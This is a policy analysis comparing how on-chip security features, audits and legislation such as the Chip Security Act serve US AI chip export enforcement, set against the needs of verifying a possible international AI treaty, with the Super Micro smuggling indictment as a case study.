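# On-Chip Mechanisms for Export Enforcement and for Treaty Verification: What Carries Over

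## What each kind of verification must establish

AI chips are high-end processors, such as Nvidia's H100, on which companies train and run AI models. Current AI chips have security functions. For example, they can prove their identity over a network and refuse to start with software that their maker has not approved. On-chip mechanisms are checks that rely on such functions. American officials want to use them to find out whether the chips that US companies sell abroad stay where the export licence allows. Researchers in AI arms control want to find out whether similar checks could let rival governments verify a treaty on AI development, if they ever sign one.

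Both groups start with the chip because it is the ingredient of advanced AI that is hardest to hide, whereas data and algorithms can be moved as files. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, defines large-scale AI work as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months and puts the price of a single H100 chip at about $30,000. Few firms can make such chips. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

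### American chips and where they end up

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls. It restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Its stated reason, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was that China could use the technology to modernise its military in ways that threaten the United States and its allies.

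In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Some sales to China now go ahead under licence, including sales of Nvidia's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An American chip's presence in China is therefore not proof of a violation by itself, and an enforcement officer has to compare the chip's location with the licence for that particular chip.

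BIS clarified in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) that a seller needs a licence whenever the buyer or the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is located. An unlicensed sale to a data centre in Malaysia can therefore be unlawful even if the chips never leave Malaysia.

Chips reach forbidden buyers through an ordinary commercial network. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how Nvidia sells some chips directly to customers, some through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and some through a few large distributors, which supply a much larger and looser group of small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they knew it meant to divert the chips.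 Foreign resellers remain liable under US law, but American investigators usually need a foreign government's help to see their books. A smuggler needs one willing company in a third country to order chips for a plausible purpose, take delivery and ship them on.

Companies in China could also rent computing power, which was easier than smuggling chips. Lawyers call it remote access when a customer uses chips in somebody else's data centre without ever taking possession of them (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top chip importers in the years after the controls began, and data centres there sold computing time to China. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyer's account in National Law Review, attributes the surge mainly to these rentals and says smuggling probably added to it, reasoning that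 few would bother to smuggle what they could rent in apparent compliance with the law.

In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting round the restrictions in this way. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) summarises it, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies from China or other listed countries access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a BIS rating of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch conversion that puts this at about 750 H100s. The duty can also arise after delivery, when a data centre starts renting out chips it installed long before. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took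 effect on 19 November and added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion.

Export enforcers must establish where a chip is and, more recently, who is using it and how much capacity they get. BIS relies on paperwork for the two newer questions, and expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers.

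### The checks inside a chip

Suppose BIS wants to know whether an H100 is still in a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and the company that runs the data centre has to show that it is. In computer science terms, BIS is the verifier, the party that checks, and the company is the prover, the party that must show its compliance. In a treaty, both parties would normally be governments, and each would be both verifier and prover.

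The chip can help by producing an attestation, a signed reply that proves its identity and sometimes the software it is running. A server sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns it with a digital signature that no other chip could have made. The chip signs with its attestation key, a secret number stored inside it. The attestation is reliable only if that key stays secret. If the company in Kuala Lumpur copied the key into an ordinary computer, it could leave the computer behind to answer as the chip and send the chip itself to Shenzhen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls the protection of this key the main security issue for any scheme in which chips report their own location.

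Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and runs its basic functions. It would include the code that makes the H100 respond to the random number, so an owner who could replace the firmware could disable or falsify the response. Secure boot guards against this by checking the firmware at start-up and running it only if an approving party, usually the manufacturer, has signed it. iPhones use the same kind of check to block modified operating systems, and bypassing it is commonly called "jailbreaking."

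Confidential Computing is a set of hardware features that keep data and code hidden from a machine's operator while the machine processes them. Suppose an AI company won't show its model to a government tester, who won't show the company the test questions. Each can encrypt its material and release it only to a program whose code both have read. The hardware then runs the program and outputs only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the secrecy would hold against everything a state could do to the hardware.

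### What a treaty would have to count

No treaty limits AI computing. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for AI), with a meeting due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains the promise. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Any account of what an AI treaty would require therefore relies on researchers' proposals, and a real negotiation might produce something narrower or more unusual.

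Baker and colleagues list hypothetical rules under which states would test leading models for dangers to international security, stop developing models whose risks nobody can manage, disclose the computing that went into each model, or restrict models built for military use. Scher and Thiergart examine three goals: locating the world's AI chips, confirming that no known data centre is carrying out a training run above an agreed size, and confirming that a model's safety test results are genuine.

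The size of a training run is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 1.5 × 2.25. An H100 can perform about a thousand trillion FLOP per second on the low-precision numbers common in AI work, or roughly 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day at full speed. A FLOP limit caps the total computation, which depends on how long and how hard the chips run as well as how many there are.

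Whatever the rule, the verifier's problem has a common structure. States would report, or declare, their large data centres and what they used them for; a declared facility is one that a treaty party has reported and opened to verification. Baker and colleagues then split the job into four claims:

- The declared work took place as described.
- The declared work obeyed the rules.
- The declared facilities did no other large-scale work on the side.
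- No large collection of AI chips exists outside the declarations.

If all four claims are true, no large violation can have happened. If the verifier can test only three of them well, a cheat will violate the fourth. If the verifier has a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation of each of the first three claims and a 20 per cent chance for the fourth, the regime as a whole has about a 20 per cent chance of catching a cheat. Baker and colleagues point out that this rule of thumb leaves out a cheat who spreads several small violations across the claims.

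Knowing reliably where chips are helps mainly to verify the last claim. It does not show what the chips did, and measuring that is the central difficulty in verifying a cap on training compute.

### The two tasks compared

| | Export enforcement | A treaty on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Where is this chip? | The core question, for each licensed chip | Needed for all large stocks of AI chips, including those a state makes at home |
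| How much was computed? | Not asked; since November 2026 BIS looks at how much capacity a data centre rents out | The core question if the treaty caps training, with the answer in FLOP |
| On what workload? | Only whether the use is a prohibited one | Which model, data and code, and whether the work was training |
| By whom? | Who owns the buyer, and who rents the chips | Which state or company must answer for the work |
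| Is anything undeclared? | Chips missing from the place on record | Hidden data centres, and hidden work in declared ones |
| Who must believe the answer? | BIS, and a court if there is a prosecution | Rival governments, each about the other |
| Who is trying to defeat the check? | Smugglers, front companies and dishonest buyers | A government with its intelligence services and engineers |

The new remote-access rule has brought the requirements of export enforcement and treaty verification closer together, though less than it may seem. The figure of 12 million points measures the speed of the chips that a data centre makes available, regardless of how long they run. A treaty verifier could not calculate total FLOP from it without knowing what the chips had been doing.

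The columns differ more in what counts as success. Avellar and Grunewald look for methods that BIS could put into practice within about a year, on a small budget and with old technology, and they accept checks that can be evaded so long as evasion becomes more expensive. That standard is sensible for a smuggling market, where catching one shipment in three raises the price of the other two. A government deciding whether to restrain its own AI programme would want much better odds before it trusted a rival. Scher and Thiergart assume it would also face a harder opponent, a well-resourced state that may control the building, the network and all the staff.

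Export law applies to each controlled chip, but a treaty could exempt small numbers of chips. Baker and colleagues would leave small-scale computing outside verification and suggest that the threshold might be as high as hundreds of thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too, because advances in training one model across many sites could let groups of around 5,000 chips combine into a large secret training run.

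BIS can accept a signature that depends on Nvidia, an American company answerable to American law. Beijing would have little reason to accept the same signature as proof of American restraint, and Washington would have as little reason to trust signatures from the chips of Huawei, which has also worked on Confidential Computing. For a treaty, each government would need grounds to trust the other's chip designers and factories, or a way to verify compliance without that trust. The United States can require foreign buyers of its chips to accept a check as a condition of sale, but a treaty party has to agree to it, and would need to be sure that the check was not being used to steal its models.

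Experts disagree on whether hardware could ever meet these demands. Estimates from those behind the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, to "total impossibility". Avellar and Grunewald expect export enforcement to serve as a trial for later agreements. The two policies may also be alternatives, at least for a while. Scher and Thiergart observe that the United States might not need a treaty if strong export controls and good security for its models preserved its lead. They add that the same controls would make a treaty easier, because fewer governments would hold large numbers of chips.

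### Three verdicts

Components of export enforcement fall into three categories when considered for treaty verification. A component is usable as is if rival states could adopt it now and both would accept its results. It is usable after hardening if it addresses a question that treaty verification must answer, but a state could cheat it, or would refuse to trust it, until engineers fixed known weaknesses, for instance by protecting the key better or opening the firmware to inspection by both sides. A new component is needed if the existing one addresses a different question, or if it depends on trust between the parties that no repair to the component can supply. The same component can fall into different categories for different questions.

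The components come from eight cases: the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported chips; the prosecution of three men linked to Super Micro; a protocol that times a chip's replies; Nvidia's system of attestation keys; a cap on training compute; FlexHEG, a proposed secure device that sits beside a chip and checks agreed rules; operating licences, without which a chip stops or slows down; and a pair of disputes over evidence, about the Nvidia customer Megaspeed and the Russian 9M729 missile. The cases are ordered from what American enforcers have or may soon get to what rival states would need, because each component's weaknesses are easiest to see against an opponent stronger than the one it was designed for.

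## The Chip Security Act and the duties it attaches to exported chips

The Chip Security Act is a bill in the US Congress that would let companies export advanced AI chips only if someone could later check that the chips had not been illegally diverted to a country such as China. US law already forbids such diversion. The bill would add a duty to keep proof that it has not happened, and its successive drafts set out what lawmakers think should count as proof.

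Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House in May 2025, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsors it in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Chip Security Act*. The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. By November the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

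On 4 December 2026 Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker who had to agree, had accepted the Act as part of the final defence package. Her anonymous sources said negotiators had made minimal changes to the Act, and expected the package to appear within days. The Act's final wording was not yet public, and Congress still had to pass the package.

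The provisions have changed a good deal as the bill has moved through Congress. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises the Senate bill as Cotton introduced it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) is a July 2025 draft that marks up the original House bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (June 2026) is much longer and is the most detailed recent guide to what the final law may contain.

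| | Senate bill as introduced | House draft, July 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year, following a study due at 210 days |
| What the mechanism must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Compulsory | Compulsory | At the Commerce Department's discretion |
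| Workload verification | A named subject of study | Apparently deleted | Not named |

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) gives the best short account of the committee's March 2026 text. It lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms, so the committee had already moved away from requiring a location check on every chip.

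### Which chips, and what they must prove

Huizenga's amendment covers chips and computers by their Export Control Classification Numbers, the codes that BIS uses to sort controlled goods. The main ones are 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The amendment also covers products with equivalent functions, but only if their makers design or market them for data centres. It does not cover ordinary central processors or network switches, and it would not cover a graphics card sold for gaming.

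The amendment also exempts every chip inside the United States. That makes sense for an export law, since those chips have not left the country, but it would hardly work for a treaty. China would not accept checks on its own data centres without checks on American ones, and the United States would want to know about Chinese-made chips, which BIS cannot cover by attaching conditions to a sale.

A second gap concerns chips exported before the rules existed. The duty applies when a company exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. A server that reached Malaysia in 2024 and has stayed with the same owner since would seem not to be covered, although BIS could still investigate where it was. A treaty verifier would need to count these older chips too, because a state could train a forbidden model on them.

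The 2026 amendment makes an important change to what the mechanism must establish. The July 2025 draft would have required exporters to secure chips with mechanisms "that implement location verification". The amendment instead requires a mechanism that allows reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, meaning a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary of Commerce names.

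Suppose an exporter sells H100s to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and the owner later moves them to another building across town. A mechanism that shows the chips are still in Malaysia would satisfy the amendment, even if it could not identify the building. Under a treaty, the same move could be a violation if the first building was a declared facility and the second was not, and that mechanism would not detect it.

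### Four ways to satisfy the duty

The House bill as first drafted defined a "chip security mechanism" in a single sentence with no examples, as the text published by the House China Select Committee shows. The July 2025 draft added a list, and Huizenga's amendment keeps it with some changes. An exporter could rely on:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
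- periodic certifications that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another body that the Secretary judges reliable;
- timed replies from the chip to a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place;
- any other mechanism that the Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that no illegal diversion has taken place.

An exporter could comply with the Chip Security Act by sending an inspector to check the chips in person. Of the possible location checks, only timed replies depend on anything inside the chip. The amendment does not oblige the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or features such as a kill switch. Existing chips, new software and in-person inspections could be enough.

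The certification route suits an American cloud company that runs its own data centre abroad. The company or its subsidiary must keep continuous, secure control over the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. The amendment calls the certification an attestation, a term also used for the signed reply that a chip produces. Here it means a document signed by people, and its value depends on whether the Commerce Department trusts them. Beijing would find it no more persuasive than a statement signed by Nvidia, so a treaty would need something else in its place.

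On-site audits do not depend on trusting a company in this way, but inspectors need access to the site. Avellar and Grunewald describe how an audit would work in their study of methods that BIS could adopt within about a year. The data centre sends its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of its racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors check the staff's credentials, compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the list, and probe the machines to confirm that they work. They photograph what they find and record the time and place.

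Export filings show how many chips a company has shipped to a customer, which may differ from how many the customer holds today. An inspector checking for missing chips needs a current inventory, and BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require one. But BIS requires inventory logs and half-yearly reports from data centres with a special pre-approved status, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that duty.

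Video inspection is cheaper than a visit. An auditor can watch through fixed cameras that sign their own footage, or direct an employee who carries a camera through the building. Avellar and Grunewald worry about fake video generated in real time, so the auditor would give unscripted instructions, such as asking the employee to hold up a code or open a particular rack. They rate video as less effective than a visit, but their ratings are judgments, and nobody has tested the methods against someone determined to cheat.

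For a treaty, the weakness of audits is that an inventory can confirm that 10,000 listed chips are in the declared building but can't rule out other chips in another building. Better cameras would not fix this. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, relied heavily in its early years on routine visits to facilities, and that this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme around 1990. Even so, an inventory by both sides' inspectors is the item on Huizenga's list that would need the least change for a treaty, provided that governments let the inspectors in.

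### Asking for the chip back

Avellar and Grunewald also discuss a check that would not require inspectors to travel. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and order the owners to send those chips within 24 to 48 hours to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would confirm that each chip is genuine and return it. If a chip arrived late or not at all, BIS would investigate or send inspectors.

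The deadline provides evidence of a chip's location because an owner in Kuala Lumpur can get the chip to the embassy in a day, whereas one who has sold it to a buyer in Shenzhen must first get it back. Avellar and Grunewald would make owners use an established courier such as DHL, so that it is harder to send the chip from somewhere else. A smuggler with a cooperative buyer might still fly a few chips back in time, since the flight takes only a few hours, but doing so repeatedly for randomly chosen chips would be much harder.

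By selecting chips at random, BIS can check a large stock with a small number of requests. Suppose an owner holds 10,000 chips and has diverted 5 per cent of them. The chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one diverted chip is about 1 − 0.95ⁿ, so 60 requests give BIS about a 95 per cent chance of selecting one. If the owner has diverted only 1 per cent, BIS needs about 300 requests for the same chance. Small diversions therefore take more requests to detect, which is tolerable for export enforcement and perhaps for a treaty that exempts small stocks.

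The burden on data centres looks modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians physically replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults, so data centres already have a routine for replacing chips. BIS could lend spares while the originals were away.

BIS would bear more of the burden. It would need a central register of who owns which chip, and resellers and foreign governments might not help fill it. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could spot a replica, or a cheap chip labeled with an expensive chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald would start with a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

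A treaty could reuse the sampling but would have to change the rest. Few governments would hand their own processors to a rival's embassy, where engineers might open them, so the parties would need a jointly run site to receive them. Meeting the deadline would also be weaker evidence, because China could lawfully keep chips anywhere in China. A chip's prompt arrival in Beijing would show that it exists, but not whether it came from a declared data centre or a hidden one. Return requests are therefore among the components that need hardening, and even then they would be useful only for counting registered chips.

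### Reports of diversion and a record of every chip

The drafts also differ on how they handle diversion and tampering. Under the July 2025 draft, export licence holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place on the licence, was with a different user, or had been tampered with. This duty would depend on what the company learned, so one that never checked on its chips would have little to report.

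Huizenga's amendment changes what triggers a report. The final rule may require people to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A chip that stops responding would then have to be reported. This is a sounder principle for any verification scheme, because the easiest way to cheat is to unplug the monitor and blame the network. But the amendment lets the Commerce Department decide whether to impose this duty, and it no longer lists delivery to the wrong user as a separate reason to report.

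The record-keeping powers do cover users, as both House texts would let the Secretary keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end-user. Under the July 2025 draft, only licence holders would have had to supply this information. The amendment extends the duty to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting a chip bound for abroad. Such a record would be close to the register that return requests would need, and to the chip inventory that researchers propose for a treaty.

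CBO expected the committee's version to require the equivalent of ten more full-time BIS employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031, and expected companies to have the requested information readily available. Ten people could maintain a database that exporters fill in but could not visit many data centres, so most of the checking would fall to exporters, customers and hired auditors.

### The study of what chips are doing

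The sponsors had more than location in mind. The Senate bill as introduced would have given the Commerce and Defense Departments one year to assess further mechanisms, and the assessment had to include workload verification, that is, checking what computation a chip has performed, for example whether it helped to train a large model or answered customers' queries. If the Secretary found extra measures appropriate, Commerce could have required them within two more years. The workload assessment was the part of the bill most relevant to a treaty on AI development, because American officials would have studied the question that a treaty verifier most needs to answer.

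The July 2025 draft, which shows edits to the original bill, appears to delete "workload verification methods", along with methods for changing how illegally acquired chips work. Huizenga's 2026 amendment includes neither. It requires Commerce to study ways of preventing tampering and leaves room for any other method that the Secretary considers suitable for preventing unauthorised use, access or exploitation. The Secretary could study workload verification under that provision but would not have to.

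The amendment's scope narrows in a similar way between its first study and the requirement that follows a year later. The study, which starts on the day the law takes effect, must look for ways to tell whether someone has illegally diverted or accessed a chip, but the requirement covers only diversion. If Congress enacted the law with these dates at the end of 2026, the first binding rule would be due at the end of 2027, and a rule based on the next assessment could come as late as the end of 2030.

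According to Eastland, Nvidia and other companies in an industry group said that tracking chips was untested and might be technically infeasible. That objection has since lost force, because Nvidia announced at the end of November that it would require some cloud customers abroad to adopt its software, Fleet Intelligence, which can report where Nvidia's processors are. A July 2026 news report, reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks as *Tech* (2026), describes significant opposition in the technology industry to the Act and the two other chip bills accompanying it.

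The same objection would be harder to dismiss if companies raised it against workload verification. A location check requires identifying the chip and timing its reply, while a workload check requires evidence about the program the chip is running, which may be a customer's most valuable secret. Customers who tolerate the first check might refuse the second, or buy from a supplier that doesn't impose it. The drafts reflect a version of this worry. The study must estimate any loss of performance, any new security vulnerabilities, and what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms at scale. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and foreign chips were available in volume.

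In *UNANIMOUS*, Congressman Bill Huizenga's office credits technical help from the Trump administration and feedback from industry with improving the bill, but does not tie either to a particular change.

### The remote-access rule

While Congress was dropping workloads from the bill, the Commerce Department separately began to regulate users. Avellar and Grunewald, writing before that change, noted that US export rules did not directly cover cloud access as of July 2026. An American providing services to train AI models might need a licence, but only if they knew the work would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation based in an embargoed country.

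The rule that took effect on 19 November made the licence requirement for many data centres depend on capacity instead of purpose. The seller, or later the data centre's operator, may need a licence once enough of the computing power goes to firms headquartered in China. A lawful chip in Kuala Lumpur can therefore become unlawful without moving, depending on who uses it remotely.

The rule still works through the hardware, since the licence covers shipping or using the chips. Two bills would go further. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), the Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let Commerce license remote access itself where it could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act, which the negotiators cleared for the defence package together with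 the Chip Security Act, also has provisions against Chinese AI firms using advanced chips remotely.

Neither the rule nor the Chip Security Act provides a way for a chip to report who is using it. BIS has to rely on data centres to know their customers, and a front company can rent chips as easily as buy them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business in public records, which would flag a small biology laboratory with an enormous computing bill. They concede that a sophisticated buyer could set up a company whose declared business explained the bill.

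Their more ambitious proposal is an audit of how much computing a cloud company provides to each customer. The company would gather its allocation logs and invoices and calculate, for each customer:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. If the company can't measure utilisation, it could assume a standard figure or infer one from power use. It would then check the total against the chip-hours it had billed and report to BIS or an auditor twice a year. Since customers could spread their work over several providers, the providers would have to share information, much as banks do to combat fraud.

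The November rule instead limits the total speed of the chips on offer, to roughly that of 750 H100s. A data centre that rents 700 H100s to Chinese companies for a year, with the chips running at half their peak speed, stays under the limit and supplies about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One that rents out 1,000 H100s for a month at the same utilisation exceeds the limit but supplies about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eighth as much. If BIS adopted the audits, it would begin to collect data on the compute supplied, which a treaty on training compute needs.

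Even then, the number would come from the cloud company's own records. BIS can compare those records with invoices, and the company risks prosecution if it lies. Under a treaty, the cloud company might be part of the state under inspection, which could fabricate matching logs and invoices. The formula would carry over unchanged, but the verifier would need another source for the utilisation figure and the hours.

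### What a compliant exporter would know

Suppose Congress enacts the Act much as Huizenga's amendment has it, and an American exporter sells 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. The exporter complies fully, with timed replies from the chips during the year and an audit at the end. It knows the chips' serial numbers, the company that took delivery and that company's parent. It can say with some confidence that the chips were not in China when they last replied, and the auditor has seen a sample of them in their racks. The exporter also knows if a chip has stopped replying, and may have had to report it. The data centre's paperwork gives it some idea of who rents the machines and how much of the capacity goes to Chinese firms.

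It would not know how heavily the chips were used in any given month, or whether they were training a model or serving one. It could not tell from the paperwork whether a tenant that called itself a Singaporean software company was passing the results to somebody else. Every reply from Kuala Lumpur could arrive on time while that tenant ran all 2,000 chips at half speed for 90 days, which would give it about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

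## The Super Micro case and the difference between smugglers and states

In that example the exporter followed the law and the data centre's operator reported truthfully where its chips were. On 19 March 2026 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They allege that the customer in one sale was a front for buyers in China and that two senior people at the exporter helped deceive their colleagues. The case illustrates how smugglers try to get past an audit and suggests how much harder a state would be to catch.

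### Company-1 and its warehouse

The U.S. Department of Justice announced the indictment in a press release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty. The account that follows is otherwise allegation, and no jury has heard the evidence.

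Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and that they directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then on to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The servers contained Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200 chips, and nobody involved had a licence to send them to China.

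News reports usually value the scheme at $2.5 billion, which is roughly what Company-1 paid Super Micro for servers in 2024 and 2025, but prosecutors do not claim that all of those servers went to China. They put a figure only on the servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million. At about $30,000 each, that money would buy 17,000 H100s and nothing else. The real number of chips must be lower, because the price of a server also covers its other parts, but it is probably still in the thousands. A treaty verifier would care about a stock that size, since Scher and Thiergart worry about groups of around 5,000 chips.

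*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, explains how the orders got past Super Micro's own controls. As Company-1 bought more, compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped Company-1 manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for its purchases. Fortune (2026) quotes a commentator who said that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. If the indictment is right, that is a little unfair to the compliance staff, who were suspicious enough to stop shipments while a co-founder of the company tried to get them released.

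Prosecutors say the servers had already gone to China by the time they were due to be inspected. For an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, the conspirators filled a warehouse with dummies, physical replicas that did not work. They staged thousands of these over the course of the scheme. In December 2025, Sun and another broker prepared some of the same dummies for an inspection arranged by the Commerce Department. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, moved them onto the dummies and their boxes, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

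According to Avellar and Grunewald, one of the defendants also posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. They propose that inspectors check credentials, test machines, and look for signs that somebody has moved the labels.

Keeping the servers in a warehouse made the deception easier, because nobody expects boxed servers to be running and a replica only has to look right. In a working data centre, a dead server would be conspicuous. Avellar and Grunewald note that location checks by timed reply reveal little while chips are in transit or in storage, because a chip can't answer until someone installs it and switches it on. Company-1's story that the servers were waiting in boxes would therefore also have explained why they didn't reply. An obvious remedy would be for BIS to treat a delivered chip as missing if it hasn't come online by a set deadline.

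### Where the case stands

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). The court put off his trial to March 2027 after his lawyer said that a grand jury had demanded documents from Super Micro and that some of them might help the defence (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026).

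Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October under a deal with prosecutors, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and the court will sentence him in September 2027. The Indian Express article *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists the four counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. His plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang did. Chang has not appeared in court.

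Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. The company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies. In August it announced that an outside law firm's investigation had found no evidence that any current member of senior management had known of the scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who no longer works there. According to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*, the company also dismissed an undisclosed number of employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its rules.

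### What the smugglers had to work with

The alleged scheme depended on commercial skills. Its members knew how Super Micro allocated servers, what paperwork satisfied a compliance department, and which freight company would repack a shipment. They had two insiders and a customer with a plausible reason to buy. Prosecutors say the motive was also commercial, to "drive sales and generate revenues".

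They also had plenty of money, though not necessarily their own. In an earlier case, KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) describes Hao Global, a Texan shell company with almost no assets. Its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, paid for chips with more than $50 million in transfers from companies and individuals with ties to China, and shipped them under descriptions such as "adapter modules". A smuggler whose customers pay up front can handle very large orders with little capital.

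Prosecutors have not accused anyone in the Super Micro case of opening a chip, altering its firmware or forging an attestation. That is weak evidence about what smugglers can do, because the auditors relied on documents, stickers and visual inspection, not on the chips themselves, and the conspirators prepared for those checks. If BIS starts to require signed responses from chips, some smugglers will hire chip experts.

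### The opponent in the treaty proposals

Baker and colleagues want verification that is effective "even against states determined to conceal non-compliance". A government has most of what Company-1 had, and more. It has laboratories where engineers can take a chip apart at leisure. It may have its own chip makers, which could supply unregistered processors or build a hidden weakness into the chips that are supposed to report on it. Baker and colleagues name untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification. A government also has intelligence services that can study the inspectors, and police who can frighten a potential whistleblower. It could have a ministry issue real leases instead of forging them.

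*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a RAND report on protecting trained AI models from theft, sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity. Its figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Type of operation | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One hobbyist, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 |
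| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | A hundred people of varied skills, a year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A thousand people, some years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion |

The Super Micro defendants fit best at level 3, and only because of the insiders. The most advanced tool that prosecutors mention is a hair dryer, which would put the group's technical skill nearer the bottom of the table. Company-1 spent more than the scale's top budget, but it spent the money on servers, and the scale counts only spending on the attack.

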